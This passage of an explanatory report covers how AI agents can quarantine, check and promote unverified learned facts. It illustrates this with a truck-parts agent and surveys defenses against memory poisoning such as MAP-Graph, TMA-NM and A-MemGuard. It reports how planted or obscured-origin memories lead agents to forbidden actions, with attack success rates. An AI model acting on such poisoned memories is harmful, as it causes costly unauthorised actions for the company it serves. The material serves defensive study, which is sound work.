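*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a more elaborate entry. It includes a signature from the service that stored it and a code computed from the text, which no longer matches if somebody edits the entry. A chain of references traces the content back through the tool that produced it to the user's original request. The entry also has a quarantine flag, which software can set if it finds a break in the chain. Like the OpenAI agents' signatures, these features guard against tampering but don't show that the claim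 is true.

### Carrying the mark forward

If the agent summarizes the forum post, the summary should keep the post's mark. If it combines the post with other sources, the result should get the strictest mark among them. Otherwise the agent could remove a restriction by rewording the claim.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, tested how much inheritance matters. MAP-Graph is a memory that several agents share. It records which sources and earlier memories each new memory came from, and only agents with access to all of them may read the new memory. On 2,700 simulated tasks in office work, software engineering and research, the researchers compared it with a version that had the same labels but checked only the memory's own, without tracing its origins. On tasks with a corrupted source, the simpler version allowed a forbidden action 36% of the time, while MAP-Graph never allowed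 one.

Strict inheritance can also restrict too much. If a maintenance plan uses the forum post for one line out of two hundred, a mark on the whole document would block the other 199 lines. Marking individual claims is therefore better than marking whole documents.

### What a marked fact may do

An unchecked fact can still be useful, so a company needs more choices than "use" and "don't use". The permissions below run from least to most risky.

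| Permission | What the agent may do with "B replaces A" |
|---|---|
| Show it to a person with its source | Tell the mechanic that one forum user reports that B fits |
| Guide a search or a question | Look up B in the catalog and ask the supplier for a drawing |
| Support a draft | Prepare an order for B that a person has to approve |
| Trigger an action that is easy to undo | Reserve one B with a supplier that allows free cancellation |
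| Trigger any action within the agent's authority | Order B and book a mechanic to fit it |

The first two permissions would have been reasonable when the agent had only the forum post. The catalog has since confirmed that B is meant for the newer trucks, which justifies a draft order and perhaps a reservation. For a brake part, the company might stop at the draft. Even the first permission carries some risk, because a suggestion can sway the person who sees it, as it did with the radiologists.

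The ordering software has to enforce these limits, because the model may not follow an instruction in the agent's notes such as "do not order on the basis of this claim."

MAP-Graph requires a memory to have a higher trust score for riskier uses. It calculates the score by multiplying several factors, including the reliability of the source, the reliability of the agent that wrote the memory, and a deduction for each rewriting. The agent needs a score of at least 0.30 to use a memory in an answer, 0.60 for an ordinary action and 0.85 for a high-risk action. For example, if the source scores 0.8, a summary keeps 87% of that, and the agent that wrote the memory scores 0.95, the trust score is about 0.66. The memory can then support an ordinary action but not a high-risk one. If the source is marked "untrusted", MAP-Graph multiplies the score by a further 0.25, which lowers it to about 0.17,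 too low even for an answer.

The researchers set these factors by hand, so a score of 0.66 does not mean that the claim has a 66% chance of being true. Even so, the check before each action reduced the share of all tasks that ended in a forbidden action from 27% to 1.5%. But MAP-Graph chose exactly the right response only 73% of the time, often because it stopped an action in a different way from the one the benchmark called for. It was weakest where the decision depended on how risky the action was, and wrongly allowed 41 of 450 such actions. The tasks were artificial, and the main tests used one small model.

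*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes deciding on restrictions when a fact first arrives. The software can store the fact normally, store it with a qualification, quarantine it or reject it. A qualification suits part B, since the claim may be true only for trucks built after 2019. A quarantined fact stays searchable but visibly marked. This has an advantage over deletion, because an agent that has deleted the forum post may find it again next month and treat it as new. Chang and Chang have not yet measured how well their design works.

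### Promotion and expiry

A company should write down its conditions for promotion before the evidence comes in, or it may be tempted to lower them when a truck is waiting. The conditions can differ by use. For example, the agent might need one trusted source to draft an order for B, but two independent sources or the mechanic's approval to place it. The record should state who or what approved the promotion and which uses it covers.

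Sharing a fact with other agents should require a separate decision. A parts agent may have good reason to keep a note about B for one depot, but an agent at another depot looks after different trucks. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MAPLE-Guard, a system that checks a private memory afresh when it becomes shared and again when another agent uses it. The survey also describes VerificAgent, in which people audit candidate memories before the software adds them to a frozen set. Freezing the set prevents later tampering, but somebody has to notice when it goes out of date.

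An expiry date deals with part of that problem. A different system, also called *TRACE* (2026), gives each stored statement a period of validity as well as a link to its source. Its example is a booking confirmation, which remains an authentic source after someone cancels the booking, but the agent would be wrong to act on it. Likewise, the catalog page for B will be authentic but out of date after the manufacturer moves the bolt holes.

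The right lifetime depends on the kind of fact. A price might expire overnight, while the fit of a part could stay valid until the next catalog. When a promoted fact expires, the software can return it to provisional status and request a new check. If a provisional fact expires untested, the agent can archive it.

The results of past checks are worth keeping even after promotion. *MemGuard* (2026) stores them with each memory, along with how often the agent has used it and which other memories conflict with it. The software uses this information to rank risky memories lower and retire stale ones. It beat the best earlier memory system in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark tested, by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points on programming and command-line tasks and somewhat more on web tasks. Checking each memory only once also helped, but less.

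The agent should also log each use of untested knowledge. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording the question that led the agent to a memory and the claims and actions that followed. Without such a log, the company can't find and retract conclusions that depended on a bad fact.

### NELL, which kept candidates apart from beliefs

The Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, is a good test of promotion because it ran for years at very large scale. Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started it in January 2010 to read the web around the clock and collect facts, such as "Troy is a city in Michigan". *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) reports on its first 67 days.

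Four programs proposed facts in different ways. One learned telltale phrases, such as "mayor of X" for cities. Another searched lists and tables on web pages, a third looked at the form of words, and the fourth used learned rules to infer new facts from old ones. Every proposal entered the knowledge base as a candidate fact, with a probability and a summary of the evidence.

A separate program, the Knowledge Integrator, promoted a candidate to a belief if one source gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several less confident sources proposed it. It rejected a candidate that conflicted with an existing belief about a thing's category. For a relation between two things, it required both to be at least candidates for the right categories. A candidate could therefore help check other candidates before becoming a belief itself.

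The threshold of 0.9 was easier to reach than it sounds. The program that looked for phrases calculated its probability as

1 − 0.5ᶜ

where c is the number of learned phrases that had picked out the candidate. Three phrases gave 0.875 and four gave about 0.94, so a fourth phrase was enough for promotion. The formula treats each phrase as new evidence that halves the remaining doubt, although NELL had learned the phrases from its own beliefs and they could share a mistake.

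NELL promoted 242,453 beliefs in the 67 days, and human judges estimated from samples that 74% were correct. The accuracy of new beliefs fell from 90% in the first third of the run to 71% in the second and 57% in the last, partly because NELL found the easy facts first, but also because its mistakes led to further mistakes.

For example, NELL had correctly classified cookies as baked goods. It then found sentences about cookies being enabled in a web browser and treated "X are enabled in" as a phrase about baked goods, so it proposed "persistent cookies" as a baked good. The program that classified phrases by the form of their words also supported the claim, because the phrase ended in "cookies". The Knowledge Integrator promoted the claim, although both programs supporting it were wrong because of the same word.

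This first version never demoted a belief, and people had only a small role, spending a few minutes on each batch of inference rules and approving 92% of the rules. Later versions could remove beliefs and took corrections from visitors to NELL's website and its Twitter followers. Over roughly the first 800 rounds of reading, people sent in about 85,000 corrections, nearly all about false beliefs. But by July 2017 NELL held about 117 million beliefs, only 3.8 million of them with high confidence, so people could have checked only a tiny share. The project released its candidates and beliefs separately, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, hosts both sets.

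NELL's results suggest that separate storage is only as reliable as the rule for promoting facts out of it, and that promoted facts should not automatically count as evidence for promoting others. NELL trained its programs on its own beliefs, so each false belief could influence the next round of candidates. A parts agent could make the same mistake if it accepted part B as a replacement for part A, then accepted part C because it looks like B.

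### Running a new agent beside the old one

A company can also hold back a whole agent that has learned something and keep the previous version working alongside it. Miller and colleagues at Motorola planned to do this with their driver-assistance agent. The agent would learn by changing rules in a formal description of its behavior, which would also list constraints it had to obey. The researchers intended to prove in advance that the agent would satisfy as many of these constraints as possible, and to monitor the rest while it ran.

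During the trial, each request would go to both versions. If the new one answered too late or broke a constraint, the system could use the old one's answer. The team recognized that this would not usually show whether the new version gave better advice. They expected to learn that only afterward, by analyzing how the system and the driver had behaved.

The truck company would face the same problem. Suppose the old agent asks a buyer whenever a part is out of production, while the new one chooses a replacement itself. The company can have both agents prepare an order and send only the old agent's. It will soon see whether the new agent exceeds its budget or picks parts from the wrong catalog. But since the company hasn't ordered replacement B, it won't learn whether the part survives a summer on the road.

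Miller and colleagues left open how much experience would be enough to stop running both versions. This is difficult to decide partly because rarer mistakes take more orders to rule out. A new agent that makes a serious mistake on one order in ten has about a 4% chance of getting through 30 orders without one, so 30 clean orders are fairly good evidence that its error rate is lower than that. To rule out an error rate of one in a hundred with similar confidence, the company needs about 300 clean orders. The calculation also assumes that later orders resemble the earlier ones, so a trial that ends in spring is weak evidence of how the agent will handle orders in hot weather.

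The stopping point should therefore depend on how serious a mistake would be. Thirty orders may be enough for windshield wipers but not for brakes. The 2002 paper describes a project that was just beginning, so it has no results on how well the plan worked.

### Authority that follows a memory's origin

TMA-NM, a June 2026 design presented in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026), is one of the strictest ways to hold facts apart. To stop planted falsehoods from causing harmful actions, it restricts how a memory can be used based on where the memory came from, however sensible its content looks.

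When the agent stores something, a monitoring program outside the model records one of four origins and assigns a level of authority:

| Origin | Authority |
|---|---|
| The user | Act |
| A trusted tool | Act |
| The agent itself | Inform |
| An untrusted outside source | None |

"None" means that the memory can't drive a consequential action, such as a payment or a change of settings, though it may still appear in an answer with its source. Anything the agent derives from an untrusted memory also has no authority, including a note that restates the forum post. If the agent enters a part number from the forum into a trusted inventory program, the program's reply is also marked untrusted.

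#### How a fact gains authority

Before a consequential action, the monitor identifies the detail that matters most for safety, such as the recipient of a payment. For the parts agent, this could be the part number. The monitor then makes up to three checks:

1. Does any untrusted memory support this detail? If not, the action goes ahead.
2. Do at least two independent trusted sources confirm it? If so, the monitor promotes the memory and allows the action.
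3. Has the user approved this particular action? If so, the action goes ahead once.

If none of these conditions holds, the monitor blocks the action. The user's approval covers a specific tool, value, amount and time, so permission to buy one B does not cover buying thirty or buying a different part.

Two sources count as independent only if they have separate identities, belong to separate organizations or systems, and don't draw on the same data. The manufacturer's catalog and the company's repair records would probably qualify, but two shops that copied the catalog would not. This rule helps prevent repetition of a claim from being mistaken for independent confirmation.

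Louck tested attacks that used compromised trusted sources. Every attack failed with one compromised source, and 67% succeeded with two independent ones, but requiring a third confirmation reduced that to zero. When the two compromised sources shared an upstream system, the monitor counted them as one and blocked the attack. Louck recommends two confirmations for routine, reversible actions and more for irreversible ones, plus the user's approval for the most serious.

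#### The model check and the benchmark

Louck described the design in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system can behave, and had a program check every state the system could reach. With three memory slots, up to two sessions and a requirement of two confirmations, the system could reach 3,270 states. No untrusted memory could cause a consequential action in any of these states without proper confirmation or approval. In the model, this guarantee failed if the monitor did not record a memory's origin when the memory was stored, or if it based its decision on the memory's content or on links that rewriting could erase.

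A system with three slots is tiny, so Louck also argued that each possible step preserves the guarantee for any number of memories and sessions. A program verified those steps for the small model, but the extension to any size is an argument on paper.

The benchmark used eight models from six developers and compared TMA-NM with other types of defense. Some tests planted a harmful instruction openly, and others obscured its origin. When the origin was obscured, 68% of attacks succeeded against a defense that scored memories by how trustworthy they looked, the same as with no defense. A defense that followed the links between memories reduced this to 47%. No attacks succeeded against TMA-NM, but with 192 trials of each kind, the true rate could be as high as about 2%.

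The monitor also worked with Mem0, a commercial memory system that rewrites and merges notes. The monitor kept each note's origin in its own record, so the origin survived when Mem0 changed the text. This is a good solution for summaries that lose the forum post's address.

The monitor took about 1.3 millionths of a second per decision because it applies a fixed rule and doesn't call a model. Asking a model to judge the memory took around two seconds.

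#### What promotion adds

Louck measured how much useful work the agent could still do, because a system that blocked every action would also stop every attack. In one set of tests, the agent completed 96% of legitimate tasks with TMA-NM, the same as without any defense. When Louck removed promotion by trusted sources, attacks still failed, but the agent completed only 77% of legitimate tasks. Promotion therefore makes the system more useful without weakening its protection, as long as the sources are trustworthy.

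The same benchmark included legitimate actions that came from an untrusted source and had no confirmation. TMA-NM always sent these to the user for approval. How much work this creates depends on how often two trusted sources are available, which Louck did not measure for everyday use. For an obscure truck part, there may be only one trusted source, and the mechanic would have to answer questions again.

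#### Limits of TMA-NM

The guarantee depends on correct origin labels. If the company marks a dealer's database as a trusted tool and the dealer has filled it with errors, TMA-NM will treat those errors as trusted. An honest source can cause the same problem. If the manufacturer's catalog misprints a part number and the agent reads it directly from the catalog, the monitor allows the order without requiring a second source.

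TMA-NM also doesn't prevent untrusted memories from influencing ordinary answers. The forum post may lead the agent to tell the mechanic that B is a good replacement, and the mechanic may then order B. Showing the source reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Finally, the monitor has to identify which memories contributed to an action. This is easy when the agent copies a part number into an order form, but much harder when it combines several hints in its reasoning to produce a value. Louck leaves this problem to future work.

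### Judging memories by the company they keep

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite approach in *A-MemGuard*, which looks for memories that lead to different conclusions from related ones. They argue that a harmful memory can look harmless by itself and cause trouble only in a particular situation, so inspecting memories one at a time will miss it.

When the agent receives a question, it retrieves several related memories, normally four. The model works out separately what each memory suggests it should do, and the software compares these chains of reasoning. If one differs too much from the rest, the software drops the memory behind it for the current task and stores the faulty reasoning as a "lesson". Before the agent acts, it compares its plan with these lessons and revises the plan if it finds a close match.

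The abstract of *A-MemGuard* reports that the defense cuts attack success by more than 95%. That figure describes the best results at an early stage, when the agent retrieves its memories. In the direct tests, attacks still changed the final outcome 6% to 43% of the time, compared with 28% to 100% without a defense. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose in some tests and fell in others. The largest drop was from 83% to 71%, for one model on health records.

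The method also needs enough good memories for comparison. Wei and colleagues assume that most of the store is sound. In one test on health records, attacks succeeded 42% of the time when the agent retrieved two memories and 4% when it retrieved eight. New facts often have few or no related memories. *MemForm* (2026) tested an adapted version of A-MemGuard and had to skip the comparison whenever there was just one record, because one record can't form a consensus.

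The parts agent would often be in this position, with only one note about part B. If it had other notes, they might count against B for a bad reason. For example, nine old notes might all recommend ordering A from the manufacturer because they were written before A went out of production. The new note would conflict with all nine even if it were true.

Consensus can still catch errors that origin labels miss. If a trusted catalog contains a misprint, ten repair records with a different part number could expose it, while TMA-NM would accept the catalog's number. *MemLineage* (2026), which signs memories and records what they derive from, suggests adding A-MemGuard's lessons as an extra check, but leaves open how much that would improve the result. A company that combines consensus with origin labels should investigate disagreements, but should not promote a fact on agreement alone.

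### Facts inside the model's weights

All of these methods work on memories stored outside the model. Each note has its own entry in a database, where software can attach an origin, a list of permissions and an expiry date. A fact in the model's weights has no such entry, because training spreads it across many weights that also help produce answers on other subjects.

Suppose developers train the parts agent's model on forum posts that include "B replaces A." The model may later write "B" in an order without retrieving any note. The ordering software can't determine whether the part number came from the forum, a catalog or a guess. TMA-NM would probably allow the order, because its first check looks for untrusted items among the agent's retrieved memories, and there are none.

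Developers can keep new training partly separate with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they train while leaving the main model unchanged. Removing the adapter restores the original model. FlexOlmo (Shi et al., 2025) extends this idea to large modules. Different organizations can each train a module on their own data, and a user can include or exclude any module when running the model, without retraining it. A truck company could in principle train one module on manufacturers' manuals and another on forum posts, and switch off the forum module whenever the agent places an order.

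Another 2025 method, by Lin and colleagues, separates knowledge more finely. Their model has a large table of memory slots, and training on new facts changes only the slots that the new text uses unusually heavily. After this training, the model's score on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary training of all the weights. The method largely protects what the model already knew, but the slots still aren't labeled by source, and several facts may share one slot.

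Separable modules are therefore a coarse form of quarantine. Switching off the forum module removes everything the model learned from the forum, including the true claims, and the company has no way to promote only the claim about B. Any notes the agent wrote while the module was on remain, so they need the module's mark too. A company that wants some of its knowledge in the weights should train only on facts it has already promoted and keep a list of which facts went into which module.

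## Choosing between checking and holding apart

Checking a fact takes time and money, and some true facts fail the check. Holding a fact apart takes little of either, but the agent loses much of the benefit if the fact is true. A company can compare the two by estimating what it would gain and lose with each.

### A rule for one fact

The comparison needs seven numbers:

- p: the chance that the fact is false
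- L: the loss if the agent uses the fact and it is false
- V: the value of using the fact if it is true, compared with what the company would do without it
- d: the checker's catch rate, the share of false facts it rejects
- f: the checker's false rejection rate, the share of true facts it rejects
- c: the price of the check
- w: what the company loses while it waits for the answer

If the agent uses the fact at once, the company gains (1 − p)V − pL on average. If a checker judges the fact first, it gains (1 − p)(1 − f)V − p(1 − d)L − c − w. The second amount is larger when

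pdL > c + w + (1 − p)fV

The left side is the loss the check prevents. It includes both p and d because a check prevents a loss only if the fact is false and the checker notices. The right side adds up the price, the delay and the value of the true facts the checker rejects.

Suppose "B replaces A" has a 10% chance of being false, a wrong order costs $2,000, and a right one is worth $200. A mechanic charges $60 to check, catches 95% of false facts and rejects 2% of true ones. On average, the check prevents 0.1 × 0.95 × $2,000 = $190 of losses, but rejecting true facts loses 0.9 × 0.02 × $200 = $3.60. After subtracting that and the $60 fee, the average gain is $126.40, so the check is worth making if the delay costs less than that.

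Factories apply a simpler version of this rule to parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* describes the all-or-none rule of W. Edwards Deming, an American expert on quality control, which uses the cost of inspecting one part and the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective one. If inspection makes no errors and causes no delay, the inequality above simplifies to p > c/L. A factory should then inspect every part when the share of defective parts is above c/L, and none when it is below. With a $60 inspection and a $2,000 repair, that ratio is 3%.

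Real checkers make mistakes, and a check is useless if no result would change what the agent does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyzes an agent that can act on a stored memory, verify it first, or abstain. It proves that verifying is worthwhile only within a range of stakes. Suppose a memory has a 10% chance of being false, the checker is right 90% of the time, and abstaining costs $50. The chance that the memory is false falls to 1.2% if the checker confirms it and rises to 50% if the checker rejects it. If a mistake would cost less than $100, the agent should act even after a rejection. If a mistake would cost more than $4,100, it should abstain even after a confirmation. A free check is therefore useful only when a mistake would cost between $100 and $4,100, and a $20 check only when it would cost between about $320 and $2,100.

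A company with a lot at stake therefore has to find a better checker or not rely on the fact, because using a weak checker more carefully can't make up for its weakness.

### A thousand facts about truck parts

The rule compares checking with immediate use. To add holding apart to the comparison, suppose the parts agent has learned 1,000 new facts, of which 100 are false, and each false fact it uses costs $2,000. All the numbers in this example are invented.

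Checking with other agents costs $1 per fact, catches 70% of the false facts and rejects 5% of the true ones. Checking with human experts costs $60 per fact, catches 95% of the false facts and rejects 2% of the true ones. If the agent instead holds all the facts apart, the limits on their use leave 40% of the benefit of the true facts and 5% of the harm from the false ones. The totals don't account for delay.

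| Policy | True facts in use | False facts in use | Total if a true fact is worth $50 | Total if a true fact is worth $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use at once | 900 | 100 | −$155,000 | −$20,000 |
| Ask peers | 855 | 30 | −$18,250 | +$110,000 |
| Ask experts | 882 | 5 | −$25,900 | +$106,400 |
| Hold apart | 900, with limits | 100, with limits | +$8,000 | +$62,000 |

If each true fact is worth $50, checking with peers loses $18,250. The 855 true facts bring in $42,750, but the 30 false facts that get through cost $60,000 and the checks cost $1,000. The company would do better to ignore everything the agent learned, which would cost nothing. Holding apart is the only policy that makes money at $50 per true fact.

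When a true fact is worth $200, holding apart has a lower total than either kind of check. False facts and fees still cost $61,000 with peers and $10,000 with holding apart, a $51,000 advantage for holding apart. But each extra dollar that a true fact is worth adds $855 to the total for peers and only $360 to the total for holding apart, so the two totals are equal when a true fact is worth about $103.

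Checking with experts becomes better than checking with peers when each true fact is worth more than about $333, because experts cost $9,000 more in fees and losses combined but keep 27 more true facts. Immediate use is the best of the four options only when a true fact is worth more than about $7,200. Below $28, even holding facts apart loses money, and the agent should ignore them.

These results depend on the inputs, and the catch rate is probably the hardest to estimate because a company may never learn about some of the false facts its checkers accepted. With true facts worth $200, checking with peers earns more than holding apart as long as the peers catch at least 46% of the false ones. A dealer who writes his posts to fool them could push the rate well below that. If they caught only 20%, checking with peers would earn $10,000 instead of $110,000. Holding apart would still earn $62,000,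 since its limits apply whether or not anybody recognizes the lie.

Holding apart depends on tight limits. If they let through 20% of the harm instead of 5%, the $8,000 gain at the lower value becomes a $22,000 loss.

### Checking in stages

A company can treat different facts differently. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 facts are worth $50 each if true and the other 200 are worth $200 each if true, with 10% false in each group. Holding all the facts apart would earn $18,800, compared with $7,400 for asking peers about all of them and $560 for asking experts about all of them.

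A staged policy does better, earning about $32,600. Peers judge every fact, and the agent discards the ones they reject. It keeps the accepted $50 facts as provisional knowledge. An expert then judges the accepted $200 facts, and the agent uses those the expert also accepts. The cheap peer check removes most of the false facts before the agent uses any, and the company pays for only 177 expert judgments.

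If a fact has to pass every check, checking can stop at the first rejection. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that stopping there reduces the number of checks without changing the acceptance rates. The check that takes the least effort should therefore usually come first. Stopping early does not reduce the number of true facts that are wrongly rejected.

Those losses limit how many stages are worth having. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a person who questions a model before accepting its claim, and finds that extra checks lower the limits on both false and true acceptances. A company therefore needs enough checks to keep out false facts, but few enough to keep the true ones. For example, suppose the truck company wants to accept at most 1% of false facts and at least 80% of true ones. If its checks are independent and as good as the peers in the earlier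 example, three checks would accept 2.7% of false facts. Four would accept 0.8% of false facts and 81% of true ones. Five would accept only 77% of true facts, so only four checks meet both requirements.

#### Shared errors between stages

All these calculations assume that mistakes at different stages are independent. Suppose each of the original 1,000 facts is worth $200 when true. Peers let through 30 false ones, and experts who miss 5% of those leave an average of 1.5 in use. Asking peers and then experts earns $110,480, slightly more than asking peers alone.

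But experts may be most likely to miss the same false facts that peers miss. The experts in the example miss five false facts out of 100. If all five are among the 30 that the peers missed, five stay in use, and the total drops to $103,480, which is less than either check earns alone. By the formula that Gorbett and colleagues give for shared errors, a correlation of only 0.35 between the two groups' errors is enough to produce this overlap. A second stage is therefore worth paying for mainly when it uses evidence that the first stage lacked, such as the part itself.

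### When time is short

*Safe Learning in Mission-Critical Domains*, a contribution to AAAI's 2002 symposium, argued that safe learning must account for the timeliness of both the behavior an agent learns and the learning itself. A parts agent could learn a way of comparing catalogs that is very careful but so slow that it misses the supplier's deadline. It could also learn the right replacement a week after the truck needed it. In both cases the truck remains out of service even though what the agent learned is true.

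The term w in the decision rule accounts for delay. If an idle truck costs $300 a day, the $126.40 left over from the mechanic's check pays for about ten hours of waiting. Waiting two days for his answer would cost $600, so ordering B at once would be better.

Peers are useful here because they answer within minutes. Their check prevents $140 of expected losses and costs $10 in fees and rejected true facts. Once they accept the claim, its chance of being false falls to 3.4%. The mechanic's check is then worth only about 50 cents more than it costs, even with no delay.

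If a wrong brake part would instead cost $500,000 on average, the mechanic's check prevents about $16,000 of expected losses even after the peers have accepted the part, so the company should be willing to wait weeks for the check. Even if the truck is needed today, the size of the possible loss matters as much as the deadline in deciding whether to skip the check.

Holding apart can reduce the harm from waiting. While the mechanic checks B, the agent can reserve one with free cancellation. The company should also decide in advance what happens if nobody answers in time, and for brakes it should treat no answer as a refusal.

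### The policies compared

The table sums up the trade-offs for a typical company.

| Policy | Cost | Delay | Protection against honest error | Protection against planted falsehoods | Loss of useful knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use at once | None at first | None | None | None | None |
| Ask peers | Low | Minutes | Moderate, but weak where peers share a mistake | Weak if they rely on the planted source | Some true facts rejected |
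| Ask experts | High | Hours or days | Good if they have time and their own evidence | Good if they examine the part or other outside evidence | Few true facts rejected, but many wait in the queue |
| Hold apart | Low per fact, plus setup and upkeep | None for permitted uses | Limits the damage without finding the error | Strong if the origin labels are right | Large until promotion |
| Peers, then experts for valuable facts, with the rest held apart | Moderate | Short for most facts | Good if the stages use different evidence | Good, with the same condition | Moderate |

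The upkeep involved in holding facts apart is easy to underestimate. Each time the parts agent gains a new tool, somebody has to decide which uses of it may rely on provisional facts. The sandbox for Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, needs similar work, though it restricts actions rather than facts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the sandbox safe but "high-maintenance", because people have to configure it for each new capability.

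### Asking only about critical actions

Experts are so expensive that the company has to ask them selectively. Spielberg and Azaria (2021) proposed in *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety* that an agent should ask permission only for potentially harmful actions, which they call critical. A separate model scores every action's criticality from 0 to 1, and the agent asks a human operator if the score is above a threshold.

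The model only has to judge whether an action is potentially harmful, which is easier than judging whether it is actually harmful, since that can take a deep understanding of the situation. Spielberg and Azaria therefore let the model score some harmless actions as critical. For example, it could flag "add some detergent to the laundry" only because detergent is dangerous in a salad. The operator has to answer a few unnecessary questions, but most harmless actions go ahead without a question.

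They suggest three reasons for a high score: a destructive verb aimed at something valuable, a dangerous object, or an object that the operator has listed as especially important. The list covers cases that need common sense. "Put the baby on the balcony" contains no dangerous word, so the operator would have to list the baby. A truck company could similarly list brakes and steering.

To set the threshold, people label a collection of actions by whether they would want the agent to ask first. The developers then choose the highest threshold that catches a set share of the actions labeled "permission required", such as 95%. If mechanics want to approve 200 of the orders in the collection, the threshold may miss ten of them. The method doesn't account for how bad those ten are, so a company should check them by hand. Spielberg and Azaria described the framework but did not build or test a criticality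 model.

Later work measured how much of the harm comes from a few decisions. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety margin as the number of random actions an agent could take before its performance probably drops by more than a set amount, so mistakes matter most when the margin is small. In the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of the agent's losses fell in the 5% of decisions with the smallest margins. Supervising those decisions could therefore prevent almost half the losses, if the supervisor always knew the right move. Truck orders may not follow the same pattern, however.

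A decision can also be worth asking about because it is unfamiliar. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), an agent acts alone if its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and asks for help otherwise. The two tests work well together. An order for familiar wiper blades triggers neither, while a first order for an unfamiliar brake part should trigger both.

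#### What too many questions do to the answers

Asking about everything can make each answer worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove that people are careless. In the truck example, an attentive expert would approve about 89% of the facts, so a 97% rate would be a warning sign. Anthropic also found that automated review matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, though the company has a commercial interest in selling an agent that runs without interruptions.

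One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) was quite concerned about permissions at first but paid less attention as the requests became familiar. Another often approved requests without much thought when in a rush. In the accompanying survey, 31.8% of respondents said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times.

Agent developers have responded by applying stricter controls to riskier actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of control in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Microsoft has likewise argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to human reviewers.

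*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends reserving experts' attention for decisions that need their judgment. But it warns that overseeing an automated system weakens the skills that oversight requires, so people are least prepared for the rare cases where they are most needed. A mechanic who only clicks "approve" all day may have trouble with the one order that needs a proper inspection. He should probably keep fitting parts himself for part of the week.

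#### Whether agents know what to ask

A selective policy works only if the agent can tell which answers matter. In decision theory, the value of a question is how much better the agent's best decision would be, on average, after hearing the answer. The agent asks only if this value outweighs the burden of asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces this principle to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966.

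Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the quantities. For each possible question, the model lists the likely answers and their probabilities, then works out the best action after each one. In one test, the agent had to guess an animal, worth 1 point, or diagnose a disease, worth 10. With the same penalty per question, it asked about the disease for several more rounds than a method that stops at a fixed level of confidence.

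Across 20 combinations of task and cost, the method matched or beat the best alternative 18 times, even though the researchers had tuned only the alternatives. Both losses in their detailed comparison came when the cost of asking was high. At the highest cost, the best policy was to ask nothing and score zero, but the agent still asked questions and scored −0.96. The models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also judged their own confidence less reliably for diagnoses than for animals. A company with past records could reduce the problem by having its software supply p, L and c from them.

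Recent models still have trouble picking out the important questions. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 43 planning tasks in which a simulated operator knew facts that were missing from the agent's records. They paired facts that changed the best plan with similar-sounding ones that didn't. In one task, an early return time for vehicle 1 changed the best routes, but one for vehicle 2 didn't.

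The researchers used optimization software to calculate the value of knowing each fact. The software looks for the plan whose worse result, with or without the fact, is as good as possible. The loss that remains is the value of knowing the fact. If one plan is best either way, that value is zero, so there is no reason to ask.

Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. Their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of the tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start. So the models could plan reasonably well but chose their questions poorly. On large tasks, asking more questions didn't make the first plan workable.

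The value of a fact also depended on what the agent already knew. On a scale from 0 to 1, the return time for vehicle 1 was worth 0.353 to an agent with only the original records, but 0.007 to one that knew all the other hidden facts. A limit on how long passengers could ride was worth nothing to the first agent and 0.141 to the second. The parts agent should therefore reassess the value of its remaining questions after each answer. For example, once the mechanic has said that B's bolt holes don't fit, it no longer matters whether B tolerates heat.

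The operator may not supply the missing information either. In 79 sessions with people, 43% of the replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. A mechanic who rejects an order may likewise say only "that won't work", and then the agent has to ask why.

### Rogers' paradox

When many agents share what they learn, each one's choice affects the others. An agent at one depot can test a fact itself or copy it from another depot with almost no effort. A model from anthropology shows that copying does not necessarily benefit the company.

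In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) imagined a species called the snerdwump that lives in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps learn individually, by putting effort into finding out what currently works. Others learn socially, by copying a member of the previous generation. Copying takes little effort, but the copied behavior may be out of date.

For a company with many depots, suppose knowing the right part is worth $100 and ordering the wrong one loses $100. Testing costs $40 and always gives the right answer, so an agent that tests earns $60. Each month there is a 10% chance that the manufacturer changes its parts, after which an old answer is no better than a coin toss and is worth nothing on average. In Rogers' model, if copying is free, an agent that copies earns

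$100 × (1 − q)(1 − u) / (1 − q(1 − u))

where q is the share of agents that copy and u is the chance of a change, here 0.1.

| Share of agents that copy | Average for a copier | Average for a tester | Average for all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | $90 | $60 | $60 |
| 50% | $82 | $60 | $71 |
| 83% | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| 95% | $31 | $60 | $32 |

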